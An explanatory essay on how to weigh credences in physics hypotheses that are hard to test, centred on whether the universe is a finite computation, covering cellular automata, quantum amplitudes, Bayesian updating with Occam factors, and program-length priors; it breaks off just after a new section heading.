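# How to Judge Hypotheses About Physics That Are Hard to Test: Is the Universe a Finite Computation?

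## What it means to say that the universe is a finite computation

Digital physics is a family of hypotheses that the universe is fundamentally a discrete computation, with finitely many bits in any finite region. Quantum mechanics, the standard theory of matter, instead treats space, time and the state of a physical system as continuous, so an exact description of even a speck of dust would take infinitely many digits. No experiment has settled which is right, and some versions of digital physics depart from quantum mechanics only at scales far too small for any instrument to probe. Physicists and philosophers still have opinions, which can be expressed as credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. We can then ask what should raise or lower those credences.

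People have used the phrase "the universe is a finite computation" for several different claims, and evidence for some of them has little bearing on the others. We therefore need to specify which claim we mean before we can assign it a credence.

### A universe made of cells

The simplest model of such a universe is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states, which all update in steps by one local rule. Take a single row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. To find a cell's next value, look first at the cell and its right-hand neighbour, and write down 1 if at least one of them is 1, otherwise 0. Then compare that digit with the left-hand neighbour. The cell becomes 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. From a single 1, two steps give:

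```
start    0 0 0 1 0 0 0
step 1   0 0 1 1 1 0 0
step 2   0 1 1 0 0 1 0
```

In the first step the cell to the left of the lone 1 turns on, because its right-hand neighbour is 1 and its left-hand neighbour is 0. In the second step the middle cell turns off, because it and its left-hand neighbour are both 1. Every later row follows from the same rule, yet the pattern soon looks disordered. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who catalogued rules of this kind, calls this one rule 30. In *Introducing the Computable Universe*, Zenil (2012) compares it with the digits of π, which pass all current statistical tests for randomness although a short program produces them. A world can therefore look random from inside even if nothing in it happens by chance.

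Konrad Zuse, the German engineer who completed a programmable relay computer in 1941, was the first to propose in print that the universe works like this. Zuse later recalled getting the idea from chains of relays. Each relay triggers the next, so an impulse travels down the chain, and Zuse thought a quantum of light might travel the same way. A paper followed in 1967 and a book, *Calculating Space*, two years later. In the book, Zuse (1969) asked whether nature is digital, analog or a hybrid of the two, and explored what a digital answer would involve. One of the models is a gas in a tube whose pressure and velocity can each be only −1, 0 or +1. Under a whole-number update rule, a pulse of pressure with a matching pulse of velocity keeps its shape and moves along the tube at a fixed speed. This is also the highest speed the system permits, a limit that follows from the update rule. Zuse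 reported that a pressure pulse without the matching velocity breaks up into alternating positive and negative values, and the energy grows without end, which is a flaw in the model.

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had taken up the same idea before he heard of Zuse. He invited Zuse to visit and commissioned the English translation of the book. In *Finite Nature*, Fredkin later reduced the idea to one assumption, that space and time are discrete at some scale and every finite volume of space-time has a finite number of possible states. Wolfram has since argued that a single very simple rule may be enough to generate everything.

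The physicist Richard Feynman came to this idea through an objection to the laws of physics. In a 1964 lecture that Zenil quotes, he was bothered that, under these laws, a computer needs "an infinite number of logical operations" to work out what happens in any region of space, however tiny. He turned the objection into a research programme at a conference at MIT in 1981. In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, Feynman (1982) credited Fredkin with all of his interest in the subject and asked whether a computer could do exactly what nature does, rather than approximate it. A computer could do this only if a finite number of logical steps were enough to compute exactly what happens in any bounded region of space and time. Present physics does not meet this requirement, so Feynman concluded that if the proposition is right, "physical law is wrong".

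### What quantum mechanics adds

Quantum mechanics has both discrete and continuous parts, so it does not describe a fully digital world, even though the word "quantum" suggests discreteness.

A beam of light consists of photons, and each photon has a polarisation, which can be pictured as a direction at right angles to its path. A calcite crystal splits the beam in two. Feynman describes light so faint that photons arrive one at a time. With a detector on each path, one detector or the other registers a whole photon, never both. If the photon's polarisation makes an angle θ with the axis of the crystal, the two paths have amplitudes cos θ and sin θ in quantum mechanics, and the square of each amplitude is the probability of detecting the photon on that path. At 30 degrees the amplitudes are about 0.866 and 0.5, and the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. A photon that comes out along one path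 then has that path's polarisation, so a second crystal at the same angle will send it the same way with certainty.

The measurement here has only two possible outcomes, but the angle can be 30 degrees, 30.001 or anything between, and the amplitudes vary smoothly with it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in Plus' *High fidelity* (2017), describes quantum mechanics as discrete in its measurement outcomes and continuous in the wave function, the full list of amplitudes from which one calculates the probabilities of those outcomes. The physicist Caslav Brukner says in the same article that an experimenter can choose from a continuum of questions to ask a particle, but each question has only finitely many answers. Zuse had this combination in mind when he called quantum physics a hybrid. Even the energy of light, the textbook example of quantisation, comes in fixed units only at a given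 frequency, and the frequency can take any value.

Amplitudes also differ from probabilities in that they can be negative or complex, so two routes to the same outcome can cancel, whereas probabilities can only add. If one route has amplitude 0.5 and the other −0.5, the outcome never happens, although either route alone would have allowed it.

A qubit is the smallest quantum system, with two distinguishable states. A bit is 0 or 1, while a qubit has one amplitude for 0 and another for 1. Two qubits need four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and N qubits need 2 to the power N. In general, this list cannot be split into a separate description of each qubit, and when it can't, physicists call the qubits entangled. At 300 qubits the list has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

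The physicist Seth Lloyd took this growth as a reason to change the kind of computer. In *The Universe as Quantum Computer* (2013), he takes it as all but certain that the universe can compute, since people build computers in it. He thinks a conventional computer could probably not simulate the universe efficiently. He also denies that the universe is a classical cellular automaton, citing Bell's theorem, which limits the correlations that any local classical model can produce. That denial is slightly too strong, because the physicist Gerard 't Hooft has an automaton theory that gives up one of the theorem's assumptions. Lloyd finds no conflict between observations and the hypothesis that the universe is a quantum computer. This agreement is less of an achievement than it sounds because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out, one can read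 the quantum version as ordinary quantum mechanics in the vocabulary of qubits, with the same empirical content. Given quantum mechanics, Lloyd's hypothesis could hardly turn out to be false, whereas Zuse's could.

### Five claims that people run together

The hypothesis can be empty if "computation" is defined too loosely. A pail of water contains so many microscopic motions that, with suitable labels for them, it might by chance run any given program for a moment. The philosopher Hilary Putnam generalized this kind of example, arguing that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. If we may choose the labels freely after the event, any universe is a computation. The version worth arguing about is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the empirical claim, that some computational formalism exactly describes all the fundamental quantities and their changes.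 This claim does not require the universe to resemble a computer. Zenil warns that even if a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) can carry out nature's processes, nature need not be a Turing machine.

The empirical claim still combines five ideas: space and time are discrete, a region holds finite information, the laws are computable, the laws are deterministic, and a classical computer could simulate nature efficiently. Each of the first four can be true even if the next is false.

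Even if space is a lattice and time advances in discrete steps, the field at each lattice point could have any real number as its strength, and specifying that number could take infinitely many digits. In his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *The Computable Universe*, Leckey (1997) therefore calls physics "fully discrete" only if field values are discrete as well as space and time.

Finite information does not guarantee computable laws either, though the counterexample is artificial. It is a world in which every region holds one bit. All computer programs are numbered, and at tick n the bit is 1 if program n eventually halts and 0 if it runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question for every n, so no computer could predict such a world. The example depends on a rule that refers to the tick number. A fixed local rule on finitely many states amounts to a finite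 table, which a computer can store, so every ordinary cellular automaton is computable.

Laws can be computable without determining what happens next. Feynman described an automaton in which the neighbouring cells fix only the probability of a cell's next state, so the probabilities can be computed but the outcome is undetermined. A machine with a supply of random digits could imitate such a world. Single runs would differ from nature's, but the frequencies over many runs would agree. Fredkin would not accept this as a finite universe, because he holds that a closed digital machine cannot produce a number independent of everything else inside it. His universe is deterministic, but information reaches each place from every direction, and observers inside can never know enough of it to predict what will happen there.

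"Computable" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a program can calculate a quantity to any desired precision. The decimal expansion of the amplitude cos 30° begins 0.8660254 and never ends, but a short program can print as many of its digits as anyone wants. As far as anyone knows, the predictions of standard quantum mechanics are computable in this sense. Feynman was asking for the stronger sense, an exact answer after finitely many operations, which continuous amplitudes rule out. Showing that a computer can approximate physics as closely as one likes is therefore not evidence that physics is digital.

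The remaining question is whether a classical computer could simulate the universe fast enough. Some physicists, including those who accept the many-worlds picture, hold that the wave function is all there is and that it evolves by its own equation even during measurement. The law is then fully deterministic, but a classical computer that follows it by the obvious method must still keep track of 2 to the power N amplitudes. For a simulation to keep pace, Feynman required that the number of computer elements grow only in proportion to the volume of space and time being simulated. Doubling the region should therefore only double the size of the machine, but it squares the number of amplitudes. Leckey reads Feynman as having shown that quantum mechanics would break this rule even in fully discrete form. This seems right, because rounding each amplitude shortens the entries in the list without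 reducing how many there are. Nobody has proved that a more efficient classical method is impossible, and Lloyd calls one conceivable but knows of none.

Feynman looked for a way around this problem. A classical theory of chance has the same problem on paper, since the number of possible configurations also explodes, but a computer can simulate it by tossing coins instead of storing the probabilities. To use the same method for a qubit, Feynman needed something like ordinary probabilities, so he rewrote the state of a single qubit as four numbers that behave almost like the probabilities of the four possible combinations of two yes-or-no properties. In the worked example, they are 0.6 for yes-yes, −0.1 for yes-no, 0.3 for no-yes and 0.2 for no-no. The chance that the first property holds is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, the chance that the second holds is 0.9, and the chance that the two agree is 0.8.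 All three are correct quantum predictions that an experimenter can check. But the computer can't toss coins using these four numbers, because no coin can land heads with probability −0.1.

### The rivals

With the claims apart, one can state the hypotheses that compete for credence. There are six worth keeping in view.

A classical automaton at ordinary scales has cells large enough for existing experiments to detect. Feynman remarked that on a simple lattice the speed of light would depend slightly on direction, so each more precise measurement could refute this hypothesis. A deterministic automaton at the Planck scale has cells about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres wide, the length at which physicists expect quantum theory and gravity to conflict; 't Hooft's is the most developed theory of this sort. A cubic centimetre would hold some 2 × 10⁹⁸ cells, each updating about 2 × 10⁴³ times a second. Fredkin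 allowed any cell size between the Planck length and the width of an atomic nucleus, a range of nearly twenty orders of magnitude. He noted that if the cells were near the Planck length, an electron would be spread over a volume containing more than 10⁶⁰ bits.

Quantum theory with discrete amplitudes keeps the quantum formalism but lets amplitudes take only finitely many values, as in a recent proposal by the physicist Tim Palmer. In an earlier, related theory by Leckey, a wave function collapses spontaneously once its complexity passes a critical value. This limits the number of amplitudes needed to describe nature, and Leckey argues that the theory obeys Feynman's rule. But its predictions for complex systems differ from those of quantum mechanics.

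In finite quantum theory, a region has finitely many distinguishable states, but the amplitudes are still continuous. The idea comes from the limits that gravity seems to place on the information in a region. Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, puts the limit at perhaps 10⁶⁹ qubits per square metre of a region's surface, and about 10¹²² qubits for the observable universe. A classical computer could simulate that to high precision in roughly 2 to the power 10¹²² steps. One could only ever read finitely many answers out of a region, but writing down its exact state still takes infinitely many digits, so one should be careful about counting finite quantum theory as digital physics, as people often do.

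Continuum quantum mechanics is the standard theory taken literally, with space, time and amplitudes all continuous. The last category is laws that are not computable. The physicist Roger Penrose has defended this possibility, and Aaronson reports that Penrose usually supports it by citing a paper by Robert Geroch and James Hartle. The argument is that some proposals for quantum gravity involve sums over four-dimensional shapes, and no program can decide in every case whether two such shapes are equivalent. Aaronson finds this argument unsatisfying. The best reason seems to be one Mateus Araújo gives in a comment under the post, that the paper shows only that one way of doing the calculation is uncomputable, and another way might not be.

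| Hypothesis | Discrete space and time | Finite information in a region | Computable laws | Deterministic | Classical computer keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical automaton, ordinary scales | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deterministic automaton, Planck scale | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, with one element per cell |
| Quantum theory with discrete amplitudes | usually | yes | yes | varies | varies |
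| Finite quantum theory | not required | finitely many distinguishable states | to any accuracy | the state, not the outcomes | apparently not |
| Continuum quantum mechanics | no | no | to any accuracy | the state, not the outcomes | apparently not |
| Uncomputable laws | open | open | no | open | no |

The two automata have the same entries in every column and differ only in cell size, but an experiment that rules out one may not rule out the other. Calling both "the digital hypothesis" would hide this.

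Credences in these six hypotheses can be added together only if no two of the hypotheses can be true at once. Fredkin hoped to derive quantum mechanics from an automaton. If that succeeded, quantum mechanics would still be correct as a description of atoms, just as the theory of fluids is correct about water. So each hypothesis has to be read as a claim about the most fundamental level of physics. The six also don't cover every possibility, so some credence belongs to the catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories stated so far is right.

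### Computation and simulation

The idea that the universe is a finite computation neither implies nor follows from the idea that we live in a simulation someone built, though popular writing tends to merge the two. A universe could be a cellular automaton that nobody made, and a simulated universe could be continuous if its builders had computers that handle continuous quantities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known argument about simulations depends on how many simulated people advanced civilisations are likely to create, and it does not assume that space is discrete.

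Fredkin is partly responsible for the confusion, because he wrote of an "Engine" that runs physics from outside our universe, much as a computer that simulates the air in a wind tunnel is not itself in the tunnel. But his argument doesn't include a builder, and on his own account any universal computer with enough memory would produce the same physics, so how the Engine is constructed makes no difference to anything we could observe. Others hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the metaphysical claim, that the computation is all there is and has no hardware beneath it. This view gives the same physics without an Engine, but leaves the puzzle of how something so abstract could have physical effects.

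The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has argued that the simulation hypothesis is close to refuted, because a lattice of bits will not reproduce the symmetries of relativity. Aaronson disagrees that it is close to refuted, but he also has a low opinion of it, because he considers it unfalsifiable and thinks it explains nothing. A universe that is a finite computation need not have a builder. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.1 to the universe being a finite computation, and 0.5 to such a universe having a builder, should assign only 0.05 to both being true. Evidence for discreteness might raise the 0.1, but it would not by itself change the 0.5.

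## What evidence can do when rival theories predict almost the same

Evidence shifts credence from one hypothesis to another only if the two gave it different probabilities. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If the odds between two hypotheses are the ratio of their credences, then

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose someone gives a classical automaton at ordinary scales a credence of 0.2 and continuum quantum mechanics 0.4, so the odds are 1 to 2. An experiment then has a result that was 10 per cent likely under the automaton and 50 per cent likely under quantum mechanics. The likelihood ratio is 1/5, and the new odds are 1 to 10.

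*Should we still believe in constrained supersymmetry?* (Balázs, Buckley and colleagues, 2012) gives a practical reason for working with odds. Calculating a hypothesis's new credence requires the total probability of the evidence, which depends on how probable the evidence was under every possible hypothesis. Nobody knows this total, but it cancels in the ratio of two credences.

If both hypotheses gave the evidence the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change their odds. Their credences can still change. Suppose the credences are 0.2 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.7 in C, and a result refutes C but was certain under both A and B. A rises to 2/3 and B to 1/3, so A is still twice as probable as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the preservation of such ratios the essence of the updating rule. Successful predictions shared by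 two theories can therefore make it nearly certain that one of them is right without helping to determine which one.

Repeated experiments can in principle distinguish two theories whose predictions differ slightly, but not two whose predictions are identical. If one theory gives an outcome a probability of 0.50 and another 0.51, a single run hardly changes the odds between them, but a typical series of 15,000 runs shifts the odds by a factor of about 20 towards the true theory. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference in probability. At a difference of 10⁻⁵⁰, simply counting outcomes would take about 10¹⁰⁰ runs, more than anyone will ever perform.

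### Equivalent for ever, or only for now

The standard example of theories that no evidence could separate comes from Newton's physics. In one version the universe as a whole is at rest, in another it moves at some constant velocity, and both predict the same observations. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this example famous, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts. (Underdetermination means that the evidence is insufficient to settle what to believe.) The philosopher John Earman gives less contrived examples. General relativity, for instance, allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived for ever could not tell apart.

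Other theories make different predictions, but present instruments can't test the differences. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, put string theory in this class because testing any prediction unique to it would take energies too high for a laboratory. The theory that the universe is a deterministic automaton at the Planck scale also belongs here if it reproduces quantum mechanics at larger scales. Later experiments can decide between such theories. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, describes how the evidence favored neither the particle nor the wave theory of light for almost a hundred years, until an experiment found a bright spot that the wave theory had predicted.

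Some theories make predictions that nobody has worked out. Fredkin hoped to derive quantum mechanics from a simple automaton, but without the derivation we can't calculate how probable his theory makes the data. That doesn't justify using a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who thinks there is one chance in ten that a simple automaton would produce the interference of photons, and that otherwise it would produce nothing like it, should count the known interference as ten to one against the automaton. A defender can restate the hypothesis as "an automaton that does produce interference", but must then divide the prior probability by ten.

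Physicists can misjudge whether theories are equivalent even after decades of study. Standard quantum mechanics uses complex amplitudes, which have a real part and an imaginary part. A rival, real quantum theory, allows only real amplitudes. Real numbers also have endless digits, so neither theory is digital. The two theories make the same predictions for a single system, because physicists can add a two-state system to the real theory and attach the real part of each amplitude to its state 0 and the imaginary part to its state 1. In 2021 Renou and colleagues argued that an experiment with three parties and two independent sources of particles could separate the theories, because real quantum theory puts an upper limit on one measure of correlation that standard quantum mechanics can exceed. Experiments then exceeded that limit, which seemed to refute real quantum theory.

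Hoffreumon and Woods (2026), in *Quantum theory based on real numbers cannot be experimentally falsified*, trace the limit to an assumption about what "independent" means. Renou's group required the joint state of the two sources to be a product of two separate states. Experimenters can check only a weaker condition, that measurements on particles from one source show no correlation with measurements on particles from the other. The two conditions are equivalent in standard quantum mechanics but not in real quantum theory, where some states that are not products still show no correlation in local measurements. Hoffreumon and Woods proved that, under the weaker condition, real quantum theory can match every prediction of standard quantum mechanics for any finite network of sources and measurements, so the experiments that seemed to refute it have a likelihood ratio of 1.

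Not everyone accepts this rescue. According to *Locality implies Complex Numbers in Quantum Mechanics* (2025), when the sources are independent, a real-number theory can match the standard one only through hidden nonlocal degrees of freedom. *Partial independence suffices to rule out Real Quantum Theory experimentally* (2025) calculates how much correlation a real model needs to reproduce the results, which rules out models with less. Hoffreumon and Woods accept that the correlations exist and suggest that distant systems could have inherited them from a shared early history. The two sides seem to agree about the data and mostly about the mathematics, but they assign different prior probabilities to pervasive hidden correlations.

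The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that every finding of equivalence is provisional in this way. A seminar outline, *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020), lists their three premises: what people can observe changes, a theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, and those assumptions also change. A better detector may therefore allow physicists to tell apart two theories that match today. Even Newton's example was less secure than it looks, because nineteenth-century physicists expected experiments with light to reveal the earth's motion through a medium at rest.

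People usually reply by accepting all this but arguing that a theory that always has some equivalent rival is in difficulty even if the rival changes each time. They add that one can compare whole systems of belief, including auxiliary assumptions. Most philosophers answer, as Philip Kitcher does, that they will worry about a rival when someone produces it. That answer doesn't remove the problem for digital physics, where people have at least proposed rivals, although few of them come with worked-out predictions.

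Laudan and Leplin also argued that a theory can gain support from evidence it does not predict. For example, continental drift implies both that regions of the earth once had very different climates and that old rocks have a changed magnetic alignment. The magnetism of the rocks therefore supports drift, and through drift it supports the claim about climate, even though that claim alone implies nothing about magnetism. An automaton theory could gain support in the same way if it followed from a broader theory that had succeeded elsewhere.

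### Credence in what nobody could test

Untestable claims cannot all have a credence of zero, although some people hold that they do, or that they have no credence at all. If nobody can test whether the universe is at absolute rest, nobody can test whether it is not, and the credences in a claim and its negation have to add up to 1.

The best-known argument for that requirement is that someone whose credences violate it will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This argument is less persuasive for absolute rest, because nobody could ever settle the bet. Another argument, based on accuracy, does not require settling a bet. Let the error of a credence be its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false. Someone with credence 0 in both a claim and its negation has a total error of 1. Someone with credence 1/2 in each has a total error of 1/4 + 1/4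 = 1/2, and so is more accurate whether the claim is true or false.

A credence of zero is also permanent, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds and zero times anything is zero. Someone who gave Planck-scale cells a credence of zero because no instrument could detect them would have to keep that credence even after an instrument detected them.

Declining to give a single number is easier to defend. The philosopher John Norton has objected that a single credence cannot show whether the evidence is neutral or counts against a claim. A credence of 0.1 may come from strong contrary evidence, or from having ten possibilities and no idea which is right. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, replies that a person can hold a set of credences instead, such as every value from 0.1 to 0.9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves this set unchanged, which fairly represents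 having learned nothing. Evidence with a ratio of 1/100 shifts the range to about 0.001 to 0.08, so even someone who began with almost no opinion would now consider the claim unlikely.

Van Fraassen, by contrast, holds that science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. Accepting a theory, on his view, requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. He argues that believing more adds risk without benefit. He is right about the risk, because a true theory is also empirically adequate, so adequacy is at least as probable as truth. If two rival theories that make the same predictions have credences of 0.3 and 0.2, the credence that those predictions are right must be at least 0.5.

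None of this determines how to divide the 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* says van Fraassen's view shouldn't be read as a rule about what to believe. The view concerns the aim of science, and someone who accepts it can consistently believe more than a theory's observable predictions. The philosopher Gideon Rosen pointed out that present evidence also fails to distinguish "this theory's observable predictions are all correct" from "they have been correct so far". A rule against believing either of two claims that fit the evidence equally well would go too far, because it would also forbid believing a theory's predictions about tomorrow.

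Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, thinks that believing in laws can justify believing in unseen things. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), he imagines sending a photon into one of the great voids between superclusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon eventually becomes unable ever to affect anyone here again. Yudkowsky argues that we should still believe it exists, because well-tested laws imply that it carries on and its disappearance would require an extra law. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in those laws should have a credence of at least 0.95 in the photon's survival. If we suppose without any reason that a speck of dust stopped the photon, that speck is what he calls an additional invisible, and our credence in it should stay at its prior value.

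This seems right, but it depends entirely on a prior that favors simplicity, because the laws with a vanishing clause fit every observation as well as the laws without one. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, so anyone who predicts the next point has already preferred some curves to others. Some preference of this kind therefore looks unavoidable, although van Fraassen considers it absurd to think that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. How strong the preference should be is open to argument, and program length is one proposed way to measure simplicity.

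The cells of a digital universe would count as implied if theorists found a simple rule for cells that generated the known laws of physics. Credence in the rule would then carry over to the cells. If a theory only adds to quantum mechanics the claim that everything runs on a grid too fine to notice, the grid is additional, and the success of quantum mechanics doesn't increase the grid's share of credence.

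Some supposed rivals are really one theory written in two ways. Magnus (2010) calls this the identical rivals response, and contrasts an argument adapted from Norton, which makes the response presumptively always appropriate, with one from Laudan and Leplin, which makes it never appropriate. Neither extreme fits the dispute over real and complex numbers in quantum mechanics. *Quantum mechanics based on real numbers* (2025) changes the rule for combining systems, recovers all the standard predictions and concludes that complex numbers are "a matter of convenience". *The Requirement of (at least) Complex Structure for Quantum Mechanics* (2026) objects that theories of this sort are only nominally real, because they still contain the complex structure in disguise. If so, choosing between such a theory and the standard one is only a choice of notation. Hoffreumon and Woods defend a separate theory,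 which needs its own credence. It keeps the usual rule for combining systems and contains extra correlations. We could even distinguish it from standard quantum mechanics if someone found two independent systems that local measurements cannot tell apart but a joint measurement can.

Someone who divides credence equally among three theories, two of which are the same theory in different notation, gives that theory 2/3 instead of the 1/2 it should get. Counting digital physics and continuum quantum mechanics separately does not cause this error, because no change of notation turns finitely many states into infinitely many.

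### What a theory pays for retreating

Another difficulty is that supporters of digital physics can adjust the theory. If an experiment finds no sign of a grid, they can say that the cells are too small for the experiment to detect. In *Belief in Belief*, Yudkowsky retells Carl Sagan's parable of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. He says the dragon is invisible, and when visitors propose to listen for its breathing, he says it is also inaudible.

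Keeping a theory after a prediction fails is sometimes reasonable. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and postulated another planet, and they found Neptune in 1846. Urbain Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's deviation in the same way, by postulating a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet exists. The physicist Pierre Duhem concluded that logic alone never compels anyone to give up a theory, and left the decision to the good sense of scientists. Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, accepts that one can always build a rival that fits the existing data, but denies that the data support the rival as well as they support the original.

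Bayes' rule can replace some of this good sense with a calculation. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 that space is a grid and 1/2 that it is continuous. The grid hypothesis does not fix the spacing, so this person spreads the grid's 1/2 evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻³⁵ metres. Each of the 16 factors of ten in that range gets a credence of 1/32. An experiment then looks for cells in the upper 8 factors of ten, down to 10⁻²⁷ metres, and finds none. For simplicity, we assume it would certainly have found any cells that large.

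This null result was certain if space is continuous, but had a probability of only 8/16 if space is a grid, because half of the possible spacings would have shown up. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/2, the odds on a grid fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and the credence in a grid falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Each of the 8 surviving factors of ten rises from 1/32 to 1/24, so a supporter of very small cells can correctly say that they have become more probable, even though a grid as a whole has become less probable. If a later experiment rules out 4 of the remaining 8, the likelihood ratio is 1/2 again and the credence in a grid falls to 1/5. An experiment that only repeats the search above 10⁻²⁷ metres has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the credence unchanged.

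Balázs and colleagues split the probability of the evidence under a theory into two factors. The first is the probability at the theory's best setting, which here is 1, since a grid with tiny cells fits the null result perfectly. The second, which they call the Occam factor, is the overall probability divided by the first. Here it is 1/2. It is roughly the share of the previously acceptable settings that are still acceptable after the new evidence.

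Balázs and colleagues applied the method to supersymmetry, a theory that gives each known particle a partner. Its supporters could explain failed searches by making the partners heavier. Balázs and colleagues compared a constrained version, which has only a few adjustable quantities, with the Standard Model of particle physics plus a simple candidate for dark matter. Searches at two colliders and in a dark matter detector, up to early 2012, cut the odds of the constrained version by a factor of about 100, mostly through Occam factors, although some of its settings still fitted the data. The calculation assumed that two of the theory's mass parameters were below 2 TeV (a TeV is a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass), and a wider range could have given a different number.

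The grid example depends on its assumed range in the same way. In every row below, the starting credence is 1/2 and the experiments have excluded all cells larger than 10⁻²⁷ metres.

| Spacings allowed in advance | Probability of finding nothing, if there is a grid | Credence in a grid afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻²⁹ m, even on a log scale | 2/10 | 1/6 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³⁵ m, even on a log scale | 8/20 | 2/7 |
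| 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻³⁵ m, even on a log scale | 8/16 | 1/3 |
| 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁵¹ m, even on a log scale | 24/32 | 3/7 |
| 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻³⁵ m, even in metres | about 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Planck length only | 1 | 1/2 |

The range from 10⁻¹⁵ metres is close to the one Fredkin allowed. The row that spreads credence evenly in metres gives an extreme answer because it puts nearly all the credence on the largest cells. Few people would choose this spread for a quantity that might lie anywhere across 16 factors of ten, but Bayes' rule allows it. Someone could also keep extending the range downwards until each null result counts for almost nothing against the hypothesis. But this puts nearly all the credence on cells that no experiment will reach, so the hypothesis also has almost no chance of gaining support.

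The calculation also assumes that the experiment would certainly have found large cells, but a grid might not produce the effect that the experiment looked for. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that Bayes' rule shows how much a failed prediction should lower credence in a theory and how much in its auxiliary assumptions. In the example with 16 factors of ten, if the credence is 0.8 that a grid with large cells would produce the effect, the null result has a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.6 given a grid. Credence in a grid then falls to 0.375 instead of 1/3. Credence in large cells falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, while credence in the auxiliary assumption that they would produce the effect falls only from 0.8 to 0.75.

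A theory that fixed its spacing at the Planck length in advance loses no credence, as the last row of the table shows, because it never predicted that the experiment would find anything. This holds only if the reason for choosing the Planck length is independent of the failed searches. The Occam factor still applies to a supporter who moves there only after experiments have excluded everything larger. One independent reason is that the Planck length comes from the constants of gravity, quantum theory and light, and physicists expect current theories to fail there whether or not space is a grid. Someone who for this reason assigns half of their credence in a grid to the Planck length, and spreads the other half over the 16 factors of ten, gives the null result a probability of 3/4 if space is a grid and ends with a credence of 3/7 in a grid.

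A theory that fixes the spacing at one value is easier to refute, but it gains more support if that value is right. If an experiment reached the Planck length and could reliably detect cells there, finding none would refute the fixed theory, while a theory that allowed smaller spacings could be revised again. If the experiment found cells within the last factor of ten before the Planck length, the fixed theory would have given that result a probability of 1, and the theory with 16 equally likely possibilities only 1/16. The odds between them would then shift 16 to 1 in favour of the fixed theory.

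## Prior odds from program length and running time

When two theories predict the same results, observing those results doesn't change their relative odds, so the choice of prior matters a great deal. Most proposed rules for choosing a prior favour the simpler theory. The most exact rule comes from computer science and measures a theory's simplicity by the length of a program.

### Weighing theories by length

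The reference machine is a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer if it has the right program. The description length of a string of symbols is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes this machine print the string and stop. It is never much more than the length of the string because, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) notes, a program can contain the whole string and print it. It can also be far less. A program that prints a million zeros needs only a short loop and the number 1,000,000, which fits in 20 bits.

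We can treat a theory of physics as a program whose output is the observations that the theory predicts. Ray Solomonoff, who founded this field in the early 1960s, turned the lengths of such programs into probabilities. Suppose the reference machine reads its program from a series of coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The chance of tossing the three-bit program 101 is 1/8, and the chance of tossing any particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ. The universal prior of a string x is the chance that a machine fed in this way prints something that begins with x. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, writes it as a sum:

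M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

Each additional bit halves a program's weight, because it is one more coin toss that has to come out right. If two theories account for the same observations but one needs 10 more bits, its weight is 1,024 times smaller. With 20 more bits, it is about a million times smaller. In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) applies this arithmetic to a philosopher who can't tell whether he is a living person or a copy running on a computer. Leuenberger thinks a program that picks out the copy's mind would need far more than 20 extra bits to decode the simulating software, so the philosopher should bet on being alive.

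The weights add up to at most 1, as probabilities must, provided that no complete program is the beginning of another. If 101 is a complete program, the machine stops reading there, so 1011 is not a separate program. Infinitely many programs cannot all have the same weight unless it is zero. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* makes the same objection to the physicist Max Tegmark's one-time suggestion that all mathematical structures have equal weight. Long programs must therefore get little weight on the whole, but the weight need not fall by a factor of two per bit, since a factor of four would also give a finite total.

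### Counting laws instead of things

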